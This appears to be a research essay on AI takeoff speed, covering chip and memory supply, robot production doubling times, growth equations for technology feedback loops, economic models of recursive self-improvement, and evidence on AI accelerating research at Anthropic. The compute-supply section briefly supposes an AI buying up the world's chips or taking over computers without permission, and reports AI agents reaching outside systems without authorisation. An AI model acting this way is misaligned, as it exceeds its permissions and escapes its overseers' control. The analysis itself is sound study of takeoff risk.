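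Besides protecting chips, packaging now joins processors and memory so closely that they can work as one system. NDTV's *As AI Pushes Growth Of Semiconductors, Chip Packaging Gets Competitive* quotes an unnamed industry executive as saying that Nvidia was giving a Taiwanese supplier billions of dollars in financing to expand. Nvidia did not comment. If the report is true, even the leading AI chip designer has to pay another company to build factories for it.

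Memory is even harder to get. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* reports that three companies make about 90 per cent of the world's DRAM, computers' main working memory, and that AI data centres will probably use about 70 per cent of the supply in 2026. SK Hynix, one of the three, expects the shortage to last until 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*).

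Money can't end the memory shortage quickly. One of SK Hynix's new plants will cost $13 billion and isn't due to start up until 2030, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*. Customers are signing five-year contracts and paying billions of dollars in advance. *AI Ate the Memory Market* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that SK Hynix has sold all its DRAM through 2029 and that Micron has sold at least $150 billion of memory in advance.

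Some developers are more independent than others. Google and Amazon design some of their own AI chips, own data centres, and can pay for much of this from their profits. OpenAI and Anthropic depend more on investors and on other companies' data centres. But even Google and Amazon need TSMC to manufacture their chips, and every large data centre needs hundreds of megawatts of electricity, as well as transformers and cooling equipment from other companies.

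A very capable AI could earn or raise enough money to outbid its rivals, but the existing supply would limit how much it could buy. A project that began with a tenth of the world's AI chips could increase its stock at most tenfold, a little over three doublings, by buying all the rest. To keep growing after that, it would need new factories or more efficient software.

An AI that takes over computers without permission is also limited by the world's supply of them. Brown's 1999 assumption that an AI could get into other people's computers was reasonable, since OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in 2026 that their AI agents had reached outside systems without authorisation.

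### How fast could robots and factories multiply?

An AI that could do physical work might eventually expand the supply of resources. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year, without nanotechnology or any other new invention. Binder used American government tables showing what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017 and what machines and buildings it owned. He then calculated how fast the whole system could grow if robots supplied all the labour and industry used its output to expand.

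Suppose an economy makes only one product, and a factory's yearly output is worth as much as the factory itself. If 30 per cent of the output goes on materials and repairs, the other 70 per cent can become new factories. Continuous growth at 70 per cent a year doubles the number of factories in almost exactly one year. Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and because there would be nobody to work in the extra factories.

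Binder found that construction delays would lengthen the doubling time, but it would stay well under two years. An economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. Growth would also start slowly because hardly any of the robots exist yet, with total production taking several years to double and electricity generation about four. Cheap oil would run out, but minerals would not stop growth, partly because mining is only about 1 per cent of output.

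The estimate assumes that AI can do almost all industrial work. Binder argues that a few exceptions would matter little. If people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers released from the other nineteen could do it, so production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This is Yudkowsky's partial self-replication applied to a country. The argument works if the released workers can learn the remaining task, but it is less convincing if that task is running a chip factory. Binder also says that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would barely slow growth. That may be right about cost, but spending more would not necessarily shorten the time it takes to open a memory plant.

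Binder's result is also about an entire economy. The 402 industries grow quickly because they supply one another, so a project would have to own or trade with all of them. A large country might manage this, and Binder points out that a country two years ahead would produce four times as much as its rival. For a single company, his calculation supports Hanson's view more than Yudkowsky's.

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, studied the slow start in more detail. They estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. They don't trust that trend, because the numbers are tiny and customers buy most of the robots for research or publicity. Production of industrial robot arms, a much older business, was doubling only about every eight years.

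They also looked at how production responded when wars suddenly increased demand. In the Second World War, American production of fighter planes went from growing by a factor of 1.25 a year to a factor of 2.8. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor rose 1.4-fold to 2.2-fold. A similar rise would make the output of established types of robot double every 10 to 16 months. This is close to Binder's figure, although the two methods have little in common.

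A shortage of one part could limit the production of humanoid robots. Motors spin fast but with little force, so most robot joints need a reducer, a set of precise gears that trades speed for force. Denain and Rivière assume that each humanoid needs six reducers of a type that factories produce at about 3 million a year. Even if humanoids got all of them, the world could make only 500,000 humanoids a year. Manufacturers can expand, and the researchers think 5 to 10 million humanoids a year would be plausible by the end of 2030 if demand jumped at the end of 2027. A new robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries.

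These estimates assume that ordinary people manage the expansion, and they leave out robots that build robots. *The industrial explosion*, published in 2025 by the research organisation Forethought, considers robots that do build robots and get better at it. It estimates that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before their growth rate doubled. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for an economy that eventually doubles every week.

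The range from one to five doublings matters a great deal. Suppose the number of robots at first doubles once a year. If the growth rate doubles each time the number of robots does, the robots will be doubling weekly after about two years, when there are 52 times as many. If the growth rate doubles only after every five doublings of the robots, reaching that pace takes nearly ten years and about 380 million times as many robots. Even starting from only a million robots, that would be tens of thousands for every person alive, so land, energy or materials would probably run short before then.

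Energy may also set a minimum doubling time. One reader of *The industrial explosion* objected that solar-powered factories could not double as fast as it supposed. Today's solar panels take very roughly a year to produce as much energy as their manufacture used. If all the energy from existing panels went into making new ones, the number of panels would double in about 0.69 of that time, or eight months. Weekly doubling would require panels that produced that much energy in about ten days.

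Davidson and MacAskill divide the expansion into three phases: AI directs human workers, then robots and factories reproduce without people, and finally manufacturers build with atomic precision. In this sequence, a project would go through years of ordinary industrial growth before it had a nanofactory that could replace its suppliers.

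## When does a loop between technologies lead to explosive growth?

A factory that builds factories forms a loop by itself. Mutual bootstrapping needs a longer loop, such as one in which AI improves nanotechnology, nanotechnology improves uploads, and uploads improve AI. Such a loop can speed up, settle at a steady rate or slow down, depending on how strongly each technology helps the next. A few short equations show how strong the links have to be for the loop to speed up.

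### A loop without diminishing returns

The simplest model gives each technology a level, and assumes that each level rises at a speed set by the technology before it. Call the levels A for AI, N for nanotechnology and U for uploads:

dN/dt = a × A

dU/dt = b × N

dA/dt = c × U

Here dN/dt is the amount N gains per year. If a is 10, each unit of AI adds ten units of nanotechnology a year.

After a while, all three levels grow at the same percentage rate, r. N then gains rN a year, U gains rU and A gains rA, so rN = aA, rU = bN and rA = cU. Multiplying these equations and cancelling A, N and U gives r³ = abc, so the growth rate is the cube root of abc.

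Suppose b and c are both 10 a year, but a is only 0.01 because AI does little for nanotechnology. Then abc is 1, and the growth rate is 1 a year, which means doubling about every eight months. If a were also 10, the growth rate would be 10 a year and everything would double every 25 days, so the one weak link makes the whole loop grow ten times slower. If a were zero, nothing in the loop would keep doubling.

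A weak link slows growth less when the other technologies can bypass it. Suppose AI and uploads also improve each other directly, with a strength of 10 in each direction. They then grow at a rate of at least 10 a year, whatever happens to nanotechnology. Nanotechnology still gains only 0.01 units a year from each unit of AI. But AI grows a thousandfold in about eight months, and by then nanotechnology has reached the level at which AI started. This result assumes that a thousand times as much AI makes nanotechnology advance a thousand times faster, which is very doubtful for laboratory work.

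The same method works for any number of technologies or industries. As Sandberg explains in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, economists can list what every industry needs from every other and assume that all output goes into expansion. The growth rate then depends on the largest eigenvalue of the resulting table, which measures how fast the fastest-growing mix of industries expands. Binder's calculation for 402 industries uses this method. Growth in these models can be very fast, but the percentage rate settles at a steady value.

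### Adding diminishing returns

Research usually gets harder as a field advances, and help from another field may also have diminishing returns. A model of two technologies, x and y, can include both effects by using powers:

dx/dt = x^f₁ × y^g₁

dy/dt = y^f₂ × x^g₂

The exponent f₁ measures how x's own level affects its progress. If f₁ is 0.5, making x four times as advanced only doubles the amount it gains each year, so its percentage growth rate halves. The exponent g₁ measures how much y helps. If g₁ is 0.6, making y ten times as advanced makes x progress about four times as fast.

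Growth is explosive, in the mathematical sense, if a level becomes infinite at a finite date. To find out when this happens, let u and v be the percentage growth rates of x and y. Dividing the first equation by x and the second by y gives:

u = y^g₁ / x^(1 − f₁)

v = x^g₂ / y^(1 − f₂)

When quantities are multiplied together, their percentage growth rates add, and a power multiplies the rate by the exponent. The growth rates u and v therefore change at these percentage rates:

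percentage change in u = g₁v − (1 − f₁)u

percentage change in v = g₂u − (1 − f₂)v

Growth in both technologies speeds up only if both of these are positive. The first is positive if v/u is greater than (1 − f₁)/g₁, and the second if v/u is less than g₂/(1 − f₂). A ratio can meet both conditions only if the lower limit is below the upper one, which means that:

g₁g₂ > (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)

If this holds, v/u moves into the required range from any starting point. Each doubling of the growth rate then takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Growth settles into a steady exponential if the two sides are equal, and slows down if the left side is smaller.

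Dividing the left side by the right gives the feedback gain, which is how much further growth one unit of growth supports after one trip round the loop. Suppose both f's are 0.5, which makes the right side 0.25. If both g's are 0.6, the left side is 0.36 and the gain is 1.44, so growth is explosive. If both g's are 0.4, the left side is 0.16 and the gain is 0.64, so growth isn't explosive.

In these examples x and y stay equal if they start equal, so the model reduces to one equation. Suppose x starts at 1. With g = 0.6 the equation is dx/dt = x^1.1, and its solution is x = 1/(1 − 0.1t)¹⁰. With g = 0.4 it is dx/dt = x^0.9, and the solution is x = (1 + 0.1t)¹⁰. The table also includes g = 0.5, which gives steady exponential growth.

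| Years | g = 0.6 | g = 0.5 | g = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 148 | 58 |
| 9 | 10 billion | 8,100 | 613 |
| 10 | Infinite | 22,000 | 1,024 |

After a year, the three cases are so close that ordinary measurement errors could hide which kind of loop produced the fast progress.

The exponents determine whether growth is explosive, but not how soon. If everything in the first example happened at a tenth of the speed, x would become infinite after 100 years instead of ten. A loop can therefore be explosive but too slow to matter for a takeoff.

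### Why a combination can do more than its parts

If y stays at its starting level in the first example, x grows only to 36 in ten years, and its growth keeps slowing. The same is true of y if x stays fixed. Progress in each technology can offset the other's diminishing returns, so the two may grow explosively together even if neither could alone.

Economists know this result from models of innovation and capital (equipment and buildings). In one model in Sandberg's survey, each adds to the other. With a fixed population, growth can be explosive if innovation's exponents on its own level and on capital add up to more than one. This is a special case of the condition above, because capital's two exponents add up to exactly one in this model. That makes g₂ equal to 1 − f₂, so the two cancel, leaving g₁ > 1 − f₁.

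Three technologies can produce explosive growth together even if no two of them can. Suppose AI, uploads and nanotechnology each have an exponent of 0.5 on their own level and 0.3 on each of the other two. For any pair, 0.3 × 0.3 is 0.09, well short of the 0.25 needed. With all three growing together, the exponents add up to 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.1, and growth is explosive. This is the best mathematical argument for treating the three technologies as a set. But it depends heavily on every link, because removing nanotechnology would leave a pair that slows down.

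The condition depends on the product of g₁ and g₂, so strong help in one direction can make up for weaker help in the other. If nanotechnology helped AI with an exponent of 1.2, AI would need to help nanotechnology with an exponent of slightly more than 0.21. But if AI could not help nanotechnology at all, there would be no loop, however much nanotechnology helped AI.

Mutual bootstrapping is a claim about when technologies arrive, so it doesn't strictly need explosive growth. Suppose building a first assembler requires a thousand times as much knowledge as exists now. The three cases in the table reach that level in about 5, 7 and 10 years. The slowest loop is not explosive, but it might still produce an assembler in that time. Showing that growth is not explosive therefore does not refute the middle claim.

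### Minimum build and test times

These equations assume that every improvement in one technology helps the other immediately. In practice, someone has to build and test each improvement first. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) calls the time needed to go once round a loop its generation time. If this time can't fall below some minimum above zero, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total by that date is also finite.

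The explosive example changes if both technologies improve only once a year. At the end of each year, x gains x^1.1, based on its level at the start of that year, and y does the same. After ten years, x is about 7,900 instead of infinite. Growth is still faster than exponential, since x doubles in the first year and more than triples in the tenth.

Ord shows that for growth to become infinite in a finite time, shortening the rounds matters more than making each improvement larger. If every round takes half as long as the last, even a fixed improvement in each round is enough. If the rounds take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on, their total length is unlimited, so growth cannot become infinite in a finite time however large each improvement is.

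One of Ord's examples comes from Ray Solomonoff, a founder of AI research, who imagined AI researchers that run on the computers they are improving. The example works like Yudkowsky's series from the 1998 exchange, in which the first doubling takes two years and speed becomes infinite after four. But if designing and building a new chip always takes at least three months, the computers are only 32 times faster after four years. From then on they double in speed every three months, or 16-fold a year, which is extremely fast but never becomes infinite.

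The length of a round of improvement varies greatly, even within AI. Ord estimates that a round takes seconds for improvements to the software around a model, months for improvements to the main stage of training, and decades for a successor to the most advanced method of printing chips. The fastest rounds change only a small part of the system, so he expects their gains to run out quickly if nothing else improves. A loop that included an assembler or a brain scan would require laboratory work, so each round would take at least as long as its slowest necessary experiment.

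He thinks a loop is likely to go through several stages. Progress starts at the pace of human research, then accelerates as AI shortens each round. Once the rounds are as short as they can be, growth may settle into a much faster exponential before it slows near some upper limit. An explosive curve fitted to the period of acceleration could match it well and still be badly wrong about what comes next.

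### Ceilings

Sandberg and Ord both treat an infinite result as a sign that a model has left out something important, not as a prediction. Physics limits how much computing a kilogram of matter can do, and a chip or an algorithm can come close to the best possible design long before computing reaches that limit. Ord adds that even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn some facts.

How much a ceiling matters depends on its height. If x can improve only tenfold, all three loops in the table reach the ceiling in two to three years, so the difference between explosive and ordinary growth hardly matters. If x can improve ten-billionfold, the explosive loop takes nine years, the exponential one takes 23, and the loop with g = 0.4 takes 90.

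Some infinities are less dramatic than they look because they come from how researchers measure progress. Ord gives the example of the average time between an AI's mistakes. As the AI approaches perfect accuracy on a set of tasks, this time goes to infinity, but the share of correct answers only rises to 100 per cent. The AI could still be unable to do any other task.

### Inputs that cannot replace one another

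The exponents may change. AI might help nanotechnology a lot while the main difficulty is design, then hardly at all once the main difficulty is testing designs in the laboratory. In the explosive example, g₁ and g₂ are both 0.6. If g₁ falls below about 0.42 while everything else stays the same, the condition no longer holds and growth starts to slow.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. In their example, training an AI has two necessary parts, and AI can improve only one. If the parts start out equally expensive, making that one free only halves the total cost. This is the same limit as in Amdahl's law, but here it also weakens the loop, because cheaper training no longer makes the next improvement much easier.

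Many economic models avoid this problem by treating an AI that is twice as efficient as twice as many researchers, but this may be too simple. Ord points out that such models describe an explosion of efficiency or labour, which may not be an explosion of intelligence. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, under this standard assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, a leading AI researcher. The paper's model therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how much work it does per unit of computing.

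The same distinction applies to assemblers. If a problem needs an idea that no current AI system can have, running a million more copies of those systems may not solve it. But an AI that becomes able to do new tasks can remove a bottleneck that extra speed would not have removed.

### Models of the whole economy

In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) asked what a new technology would have to do to make the whole economy grow much faster. His model has one loop, in which capital produces more capital. Capital here includes skills and knowledge as well as machines.

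Investors want a return of about 3 per cent a year, plus the growth rate of consumption per person. Hanson assumed that they receive only half of what their projects produce, because other people benefit too, for instance by copying an invention. With population growing at 1.4 per cent a year, as it was then, his equations give:

total return = 1.6% / (0.5 − s)

where s is the share of capital that people use to make more capital. When s is 34 per cent, the total return is 10 per cent a year and consumption per person grows by 2 per cent, roughly as in the 1990s. At 45 per cent, the return is 32 per cent and growth is 13 per cent. At 49 per cent, they are 160 per cent and 77 per cent.

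Even the worst project that still gets funded has to earn this return, so a few spectacular investments are not enough. Hanson concluded that a technology would have to improve almost every kind of capital. He wrote that free electricity would do little in the short term, because consumers pay mostly for its delivery. He found it hard to see how any single technology could improve capital so broadly, although many technologies together might do so in about 150 years.

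Hanson's argument is a serious problem for a seed technology that mainly makes goods cheaper. It is a weaker objection to AI and uploads because they could do skilled work, which nearly every project uses. In his survey, Sandberg describes another of Hanson's models, from 1998, in which machines replace human workers and the economy doubles in months. Sandberg expects brain emulations to have similar effects. In his essay, Hanson also says little about a loop confined to AI research, which could speed up for some time while the rest of the economy changed slowly.

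In a review of economic models of advanced AI, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would be enough to greatly increase growth, because machines could make more machines. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone. A nanofactory that copied itself could therefore accelerate growth even if it contributed nothing to science, as long as it had enough materials and energy.

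### Models of feedback in research

Sandberg's survey also covers older loops between people and ideas. In the economist Michael Kremer's model, a larger population has more ideas, better technology feeds more people, and population growth becomes explosive. In Solomonoff's similar account of computing, AI systems join the community of computer scientists, the larger community makes computing cheaper, and cheaper computing makes more AI affordable.

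Solomonoff assumed that computing per dollar would at first double every four years. If spending on AI is high enough to double the research community in the first year, his model reaches infinity in four to five years. With a hundredth of that spending, it takes a little over 21 years, so the date changes much less than the spending does. But the model assumes that doubling the number of researchers always halves the time computers take to improve, which Hanson doubted.

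Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) is mainly about how large a return in thinking ability comes from using existing ability to make minds larger, faster or better designed. In the terms used here, the question is whether AI could have a feedback gain above one on its own. Yudkowsky discusses evidence from human evolution, chess programs and computer hardware, and proposes that researchers write down exact curves for these returns, but he does not offer a fitted model of the loop.

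Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, written for the funder Open Philanthropy, is quantitative throughout. In the model, AI gradually takes over tasks in ordinary production, software research and hardware research. Better software and hardware produce more capable AI, and the growing economy pays for more computing. The model gives a speed for takeoff as well as a threshold. Davidson measured that speed as the time between AI being able to do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and being able to do all of them.

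Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) has a similar loop. Investment buys computing and funds research on hardware and algorithms, the resulting AI automates work, and the additional output pays for more investment. GATE includes several of the obstacles discussed above, such as the cost of expanding quickly, limits on hardware efficiency, scarce energy and the heat computers give off. But it leaves out productivity gains that do not come through AI. If an AI in the model invented a nanofactory or a better way to make steel, the economy would not gain from the invention itself.

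Forethought's 2025 paper on types of intelligence explosion separates three loops: AI improves AI software, AI improves chip technology, and AI and robots expand chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays because software can improve on existing computers. Better chips have to be designed and manufactured, and producing many more chips requires building factories. Separating the loops lets us ask which can explode alone and which need another loop, as in the example with two technologies.

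*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to a network of research fields. Progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth is explosive if these effects together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, fully automating software research and only 5 per cent of work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation spreads fast enough. A minimum generation time would keep growth finite, though it might still be extremely fast.

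Cunningham and colleagues start with algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing it takes to train an AI of a given ability. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and it then finds still better algorithms. They measure the strength of each effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 per cent change in another. The exponents f and g are also elasticities. The strength of a loop with several steps is the product of the elasticities along it. If the sum of these products and the direct effect of existing algorithms on further progress is more than one, AI improves at an accelerating rate without any increase in computing or human labour.

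Cunningham and colleagues then let AI earn money that pays for more computing and data. This adds two terms to the feedback gain, one for the resources used to train AI and one for those used in AI research. Suppose the software loop contributes 0.6 and the two economic terms contribute 0.25 and 0.2. Each is below the threshold of 1, but together they come to 1.05. The economic feedback takes longer because someone has to build the data centres. They roughly estimate that the software loop is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself.

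They also warn that AI could improve explosively at optimising algorithms without improving much at other work. A program can check within minutes whether a new algorithm runs faster, so an AI gets much more feedback on that skill than on chemistry or neuroscience. An explosion in AI research would not necessarily carry over to assemblers or uploads.

### Nanotechnology and uploads in the models

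| Model | Loops | Nanotechnology or uploads |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson, 1998 growth essay | Capital makes more capital | Neither is a variable |
| Models in Sandberg's survey | People and ideas; capital and innovation; AI and computing | Sandberg discusses uploads as workers that people can copy; nanotechnology is not a variable |
| Yudkowsky, 2013 | Intelligence improves software and hardware for more intelligence | Neither is a variable |
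| Davidson, 2023 | Software research; hardware research; economic output | Neither is a variable |
| *GATE* | Output pays for computing and for hardware and software research | Neither is a variable |
| Forethought, 2025 | Software; chip technology; chip production | Neither is a variable |
| Davidson and colleagues, 2026 | Research fields help one another; output pays for research | The network could include them, but the simulation uses trends in AI |
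| Cunningham and colleagues | Algorithms and AI capability; output pays for computing and data | Neither is a variable |

Forethought's loops do not explicitly include nanotechnology, but it could enter them through computing, because assemblers might make better chips or make chips faster. The loops would still leave out better instruments for brain research and the work of inventing an assembler. Uploads can take the place of AI workers in Hanson's economic models, but those models start once workers can be copied, so they do not cover how AI or nanotechnology would bring the first upload closer.

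A model of mutual bootstrapping would need at least nine exponents, three for the technologies' effects on their own progress and six for their effects on one another. It would also need minimum times for the experiments. Researchers can estimate some of the numbers for AI from years of data on software, chips and spending. For assemblers, the available data are a few success rates from one company's experiments, which is far too little to show how progress responds to better AI.

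## How have takeoff models of this kind fared against evidence?

Nobody can yet test a complete model of mutual bootstrapping, but we can check parts of the argument by comparing old forecasts with what happened, measuring how much one technology helps another, and looking for cases where progress in one field sped up another.

The last check is the most direct, but it needs a record of how fast the second field was moving beforehand. There is a partial record for brain mapping and almost none for assemblers. Even for brain mapping, nobody has worked out how much of the fall in cost came from AI and how much from better microscopes. Most measurements of single links cover only one step. For example, AI raised the success rate of protein design about a hundredfold, but nobody knows how much sooner that will bring an assembler.

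### The forecasts of 1996 to 2000

In a November 1996 message headed *Nanotechnology*, Yudkowsky told someone *Fortune* had interviewed that "human history ends in less than thirty years". He estimated the brain's speed at 10¹⁷ operations a second and that of computers at the time at 10¹², doubling every 18 months. A hundred-thousandfold increase takes about 17 doublings, or 25 years, so computers would match the brain in late 2021. He expected them to then take over the research and reach unlimited speed within three years, which puts the singularity in about 2025. In the same message he called these arguments "actually totally implausible", and thought they were too optimistic in one way and too pessimistic in another.

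The table compares this forecast and others from the period with the position in late 2026.

| Subject | Forecast | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Yudkowsky, 1996: 10¹⁷ operations a second by about 2021 (implied) | Reached in 2018 |
| Hardware | Brown, January 1999: much faster than the human mind between 2010 and 2020 | Right on Moravec's estimate of the brain, but not on Bostrom's |
| Assemblers | Yudkowsky, August 1999: 2010 | None exists |
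| Assemblers | Brown, 2000: basic nanotechnology between 2010 and 2030 | None exists, with four years left |
| Uploads | Den Otter, August 1999: perhaps feasible by 2020 | Not feasible |
| Uploads | Yudkowsky, August 1999: 2040 | Not yet due |
| Uploads | Brown, 2000: brain simulation between 2030 and 2050 | Not yet due |
| Self-improving AI | Yudkowsky, 1996: singularity in about 2025 | Has not happened |
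| Self-improving AI | Yudkowsky, August 1999: AI in 2020 | Not in the sense he meant |
| Self-improving AI | Brown, January 1999: superintelligence between 2010 and 2030, if seed AI is fairly easy | AI helps to develop its successors, but there is no superintelligence |

The hardware forecasts did best. Engineers had been measuring the growth of computing power for decades, so forecasters had a trend to extend. For assemblers and uploads, they had only their intuition about how hard the problem was, and every date they predicted that has since passed was wrong. All the forecasts come from three members of one mailing list, who are a poor sample of forecasters in general.

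Yudkowsky's 1996 forecast failed because he assumed that a computer as fast as a brain could do a researcher's job. Eight years after the fastest supercomputer passed his figure for the brain's speed, no publicly known AI runs a research programme without people.

Yudkowsky also changed his mind about whether AI or nanotechnology would come first. In 1996 he expected minds greater than ours long before nanotechnology became familiar, but his 1999 dates put nanotechnology ten years ahead of AI. In his plan for building a seed AI, he set a deadline of 2010, or preferably 2005, because he wanted to finish before anyone could fight a war with nanotechnology. He said this deadline was not the most likely date. He missed it, but the weapons he feared did not arrive either. He had thought it equally possible that both fields would develop more slowly, as they did.

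### What follows from AI coming first

Yudkowsky predicted that nanotechnology would arrive in 2010 and uploading four years later. Nanotechnology did not arrive in 2010, so the four-year estimate has not been tested and could still be right. However, the missed date is a reason to trust it less, because he relied on the same judgement of difficulty for both numbers.

The links from AI to nanotechnology and uploads may already be testable, depending on what counts as AI arriving. If any useful AI counts, it arrived years ago and no assembler or upload has followed, which counts against the middle claim. If the AI must be able to run a research programme alone, it has not arrived yet. Anyone defending the claim needs to choose a standard in advance, because they can never be proved wrong if they keep raising it.

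Brown expected a sudden jump when someone switched on an AI that could write software as well as a person does, with programming going from "speed X" to perhaps X⁶. By late 2026 AI systems were writing software at about a professional's level on many tasks, and no such jump had happened. AI had improved gradually, using more computing power at each stage, which left little unused computing power for a newly finished program to exploit. Brown could fairly reply that his scenario depended on much faster hardware, and that this condition had not been met. That would defend his reasoning, but it would also concede that the scenario does not describe the AI people built.

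Under the strong claim, it makes little difference which technology arrives first. Only one order will actually occur, so nobody will find out whether an early assembler would have produced AI. People can still fully test only the links that start from AI.

### Who predicted better in the 2008 debate?

The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate produced more predictions that we can check. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an essay written about fifteen years after the debate began, reviewed the blog posts and later material from 2008 to 2013 and scored the predictions that events had tested.

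| Question | Who did better, according to the essay | Qualification or objection |
|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc, a huge database of facts entered by hand, a promising route to AI? | Yudkowsky, who said no | Hanson had partly conceded by 2011 |
| Would AI come before uploads? | Yudkowsky, who said yes | Both men were very unsure of their dates |
| Could different AIs easily share what they had learned? | Hanson, who said yes | Two commenters gave this to Yudkowsky |
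| Would an improvement to one AI help others? | Hanson, who said yes | Yudkowsky had become less confident by 2011 |
| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Hanson, who doubted it | Newer small models can match older large ones |
| Would AI need the knowledge that people had built up? | Perhaps Hanson, who said yes | AlphaGo Zero mastered Go without human games |

The essay concludes that Hanson probably did a little better, though the result could be anything from a tie to a clear win. Yudkowsky had roughly estimated that a mind as clever as a person's could run on an ordinary desktop computer from 2008, and possibly on one from 1996. Someone who believed him would have been very surprised by how much computing power modern AI turned out to need. The estimate could still be right, because a much better program might exist that nobody has found.

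There are serious objections to the scoring. One commenter pointed out that averaging two trained networks works for some image generators, but language models can't swap what they have learned in any comparable way. Another said that developers mostly retrain their systems and reuse very little. This commenter thought Yudkowsky had clearly won on short timelines and very general AI designs, and Hanson on the importance of computing power, heavy investment and large projects that sell their output to the world. Two of the wins the scoring gives Hanson also overlap, because sharing knowledge and sharing improvements both depend on AI systems having similar designs. Counting them separately makes his lead look larger.

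None of the scored questions addresses the central disagreement. Yudkowsky defined "FOOM" as an AI becoming vastly more capable within weeks or hours, and then delivering advances that "probably" included full molecular nanotechnology. Neither part of this scenario has been tested.

In November 2026 Anthropic withheld evidence about how AI was speeding up its research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, as saying that publishing it would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". If he is right, improvements transfer easily between projects, as Hanson expected. But a company can keep them to itself and gain some of the local advantage that Yudkowsky predicted for a different reason.

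### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI improving AI is the only loop that anyone can measure today. Anthropic has said it will take extra safety measures when AI doubles the speed of progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the doubling must plausibly be due to AI rather than more computing power or other inputs.

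Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that it did not believe it had reached that line, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). METR then spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing staff, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The assessment compares progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, mainly using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores.

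| Estimate, in 2026 | Who made it | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Risk report, August | Anthropic | Less than 2 times |
| Technical document for Claude Opus 5.5, September | Anthropic | At least 1.5 times |
| Technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | 1.7 times |
| Trend in benchmark scores, November | METR, using Anthropic's data | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
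| Overall judgement, November | METR | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the Haiku document's because it includes newer, unreleased models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. On that estimate, if progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI.

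Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. That is plausible, but the intervals include values well below two, and METR's comparison period may not be the one Anthropic's rule requires. METR also warns that progress may have been unusually slow before October 2025, which would exaggerate the change. Anthropic said in a filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

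Outsiders cannot check much of this, because all the data came from Anthropic and the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR thinks the company's August report understated the acceleration. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and promised that the company would do its own analysis.

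Other figures are entirely self-reported. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes an index on which Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a brief instruction, under human oversight. Claude led 26 per cent of the measured work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, but did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge AI's work.

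The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, and its own 2025 trial with experienced developers gives good reason for that. According to IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？*, the developers expected AI to make them 24 per cent faster and, although it slowed them down, still believed afterwards that it had made them 20 per cent faster. Even if a person does work 12 times faster, the company may have to wait for a training run or someone else's decision.

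AI progress can speed up without becoming self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that it would keep accelerating without more people or computing power if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark scores, raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9 per cent. At that rate, a ten-point gain makes research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with about 4 times at 15 per cent. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough", though it seems to be getting stronger.

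This is compatible with METR's finding. A loop below the threshold can still double the speed of research, but the acceleration fades unless something else sustains it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same distinction, and adds that a loop can pass the threshold before anyone notices an acceleration. It also shows that organisations that share improvements can form a self-sustaining loop together even if none has one alone.

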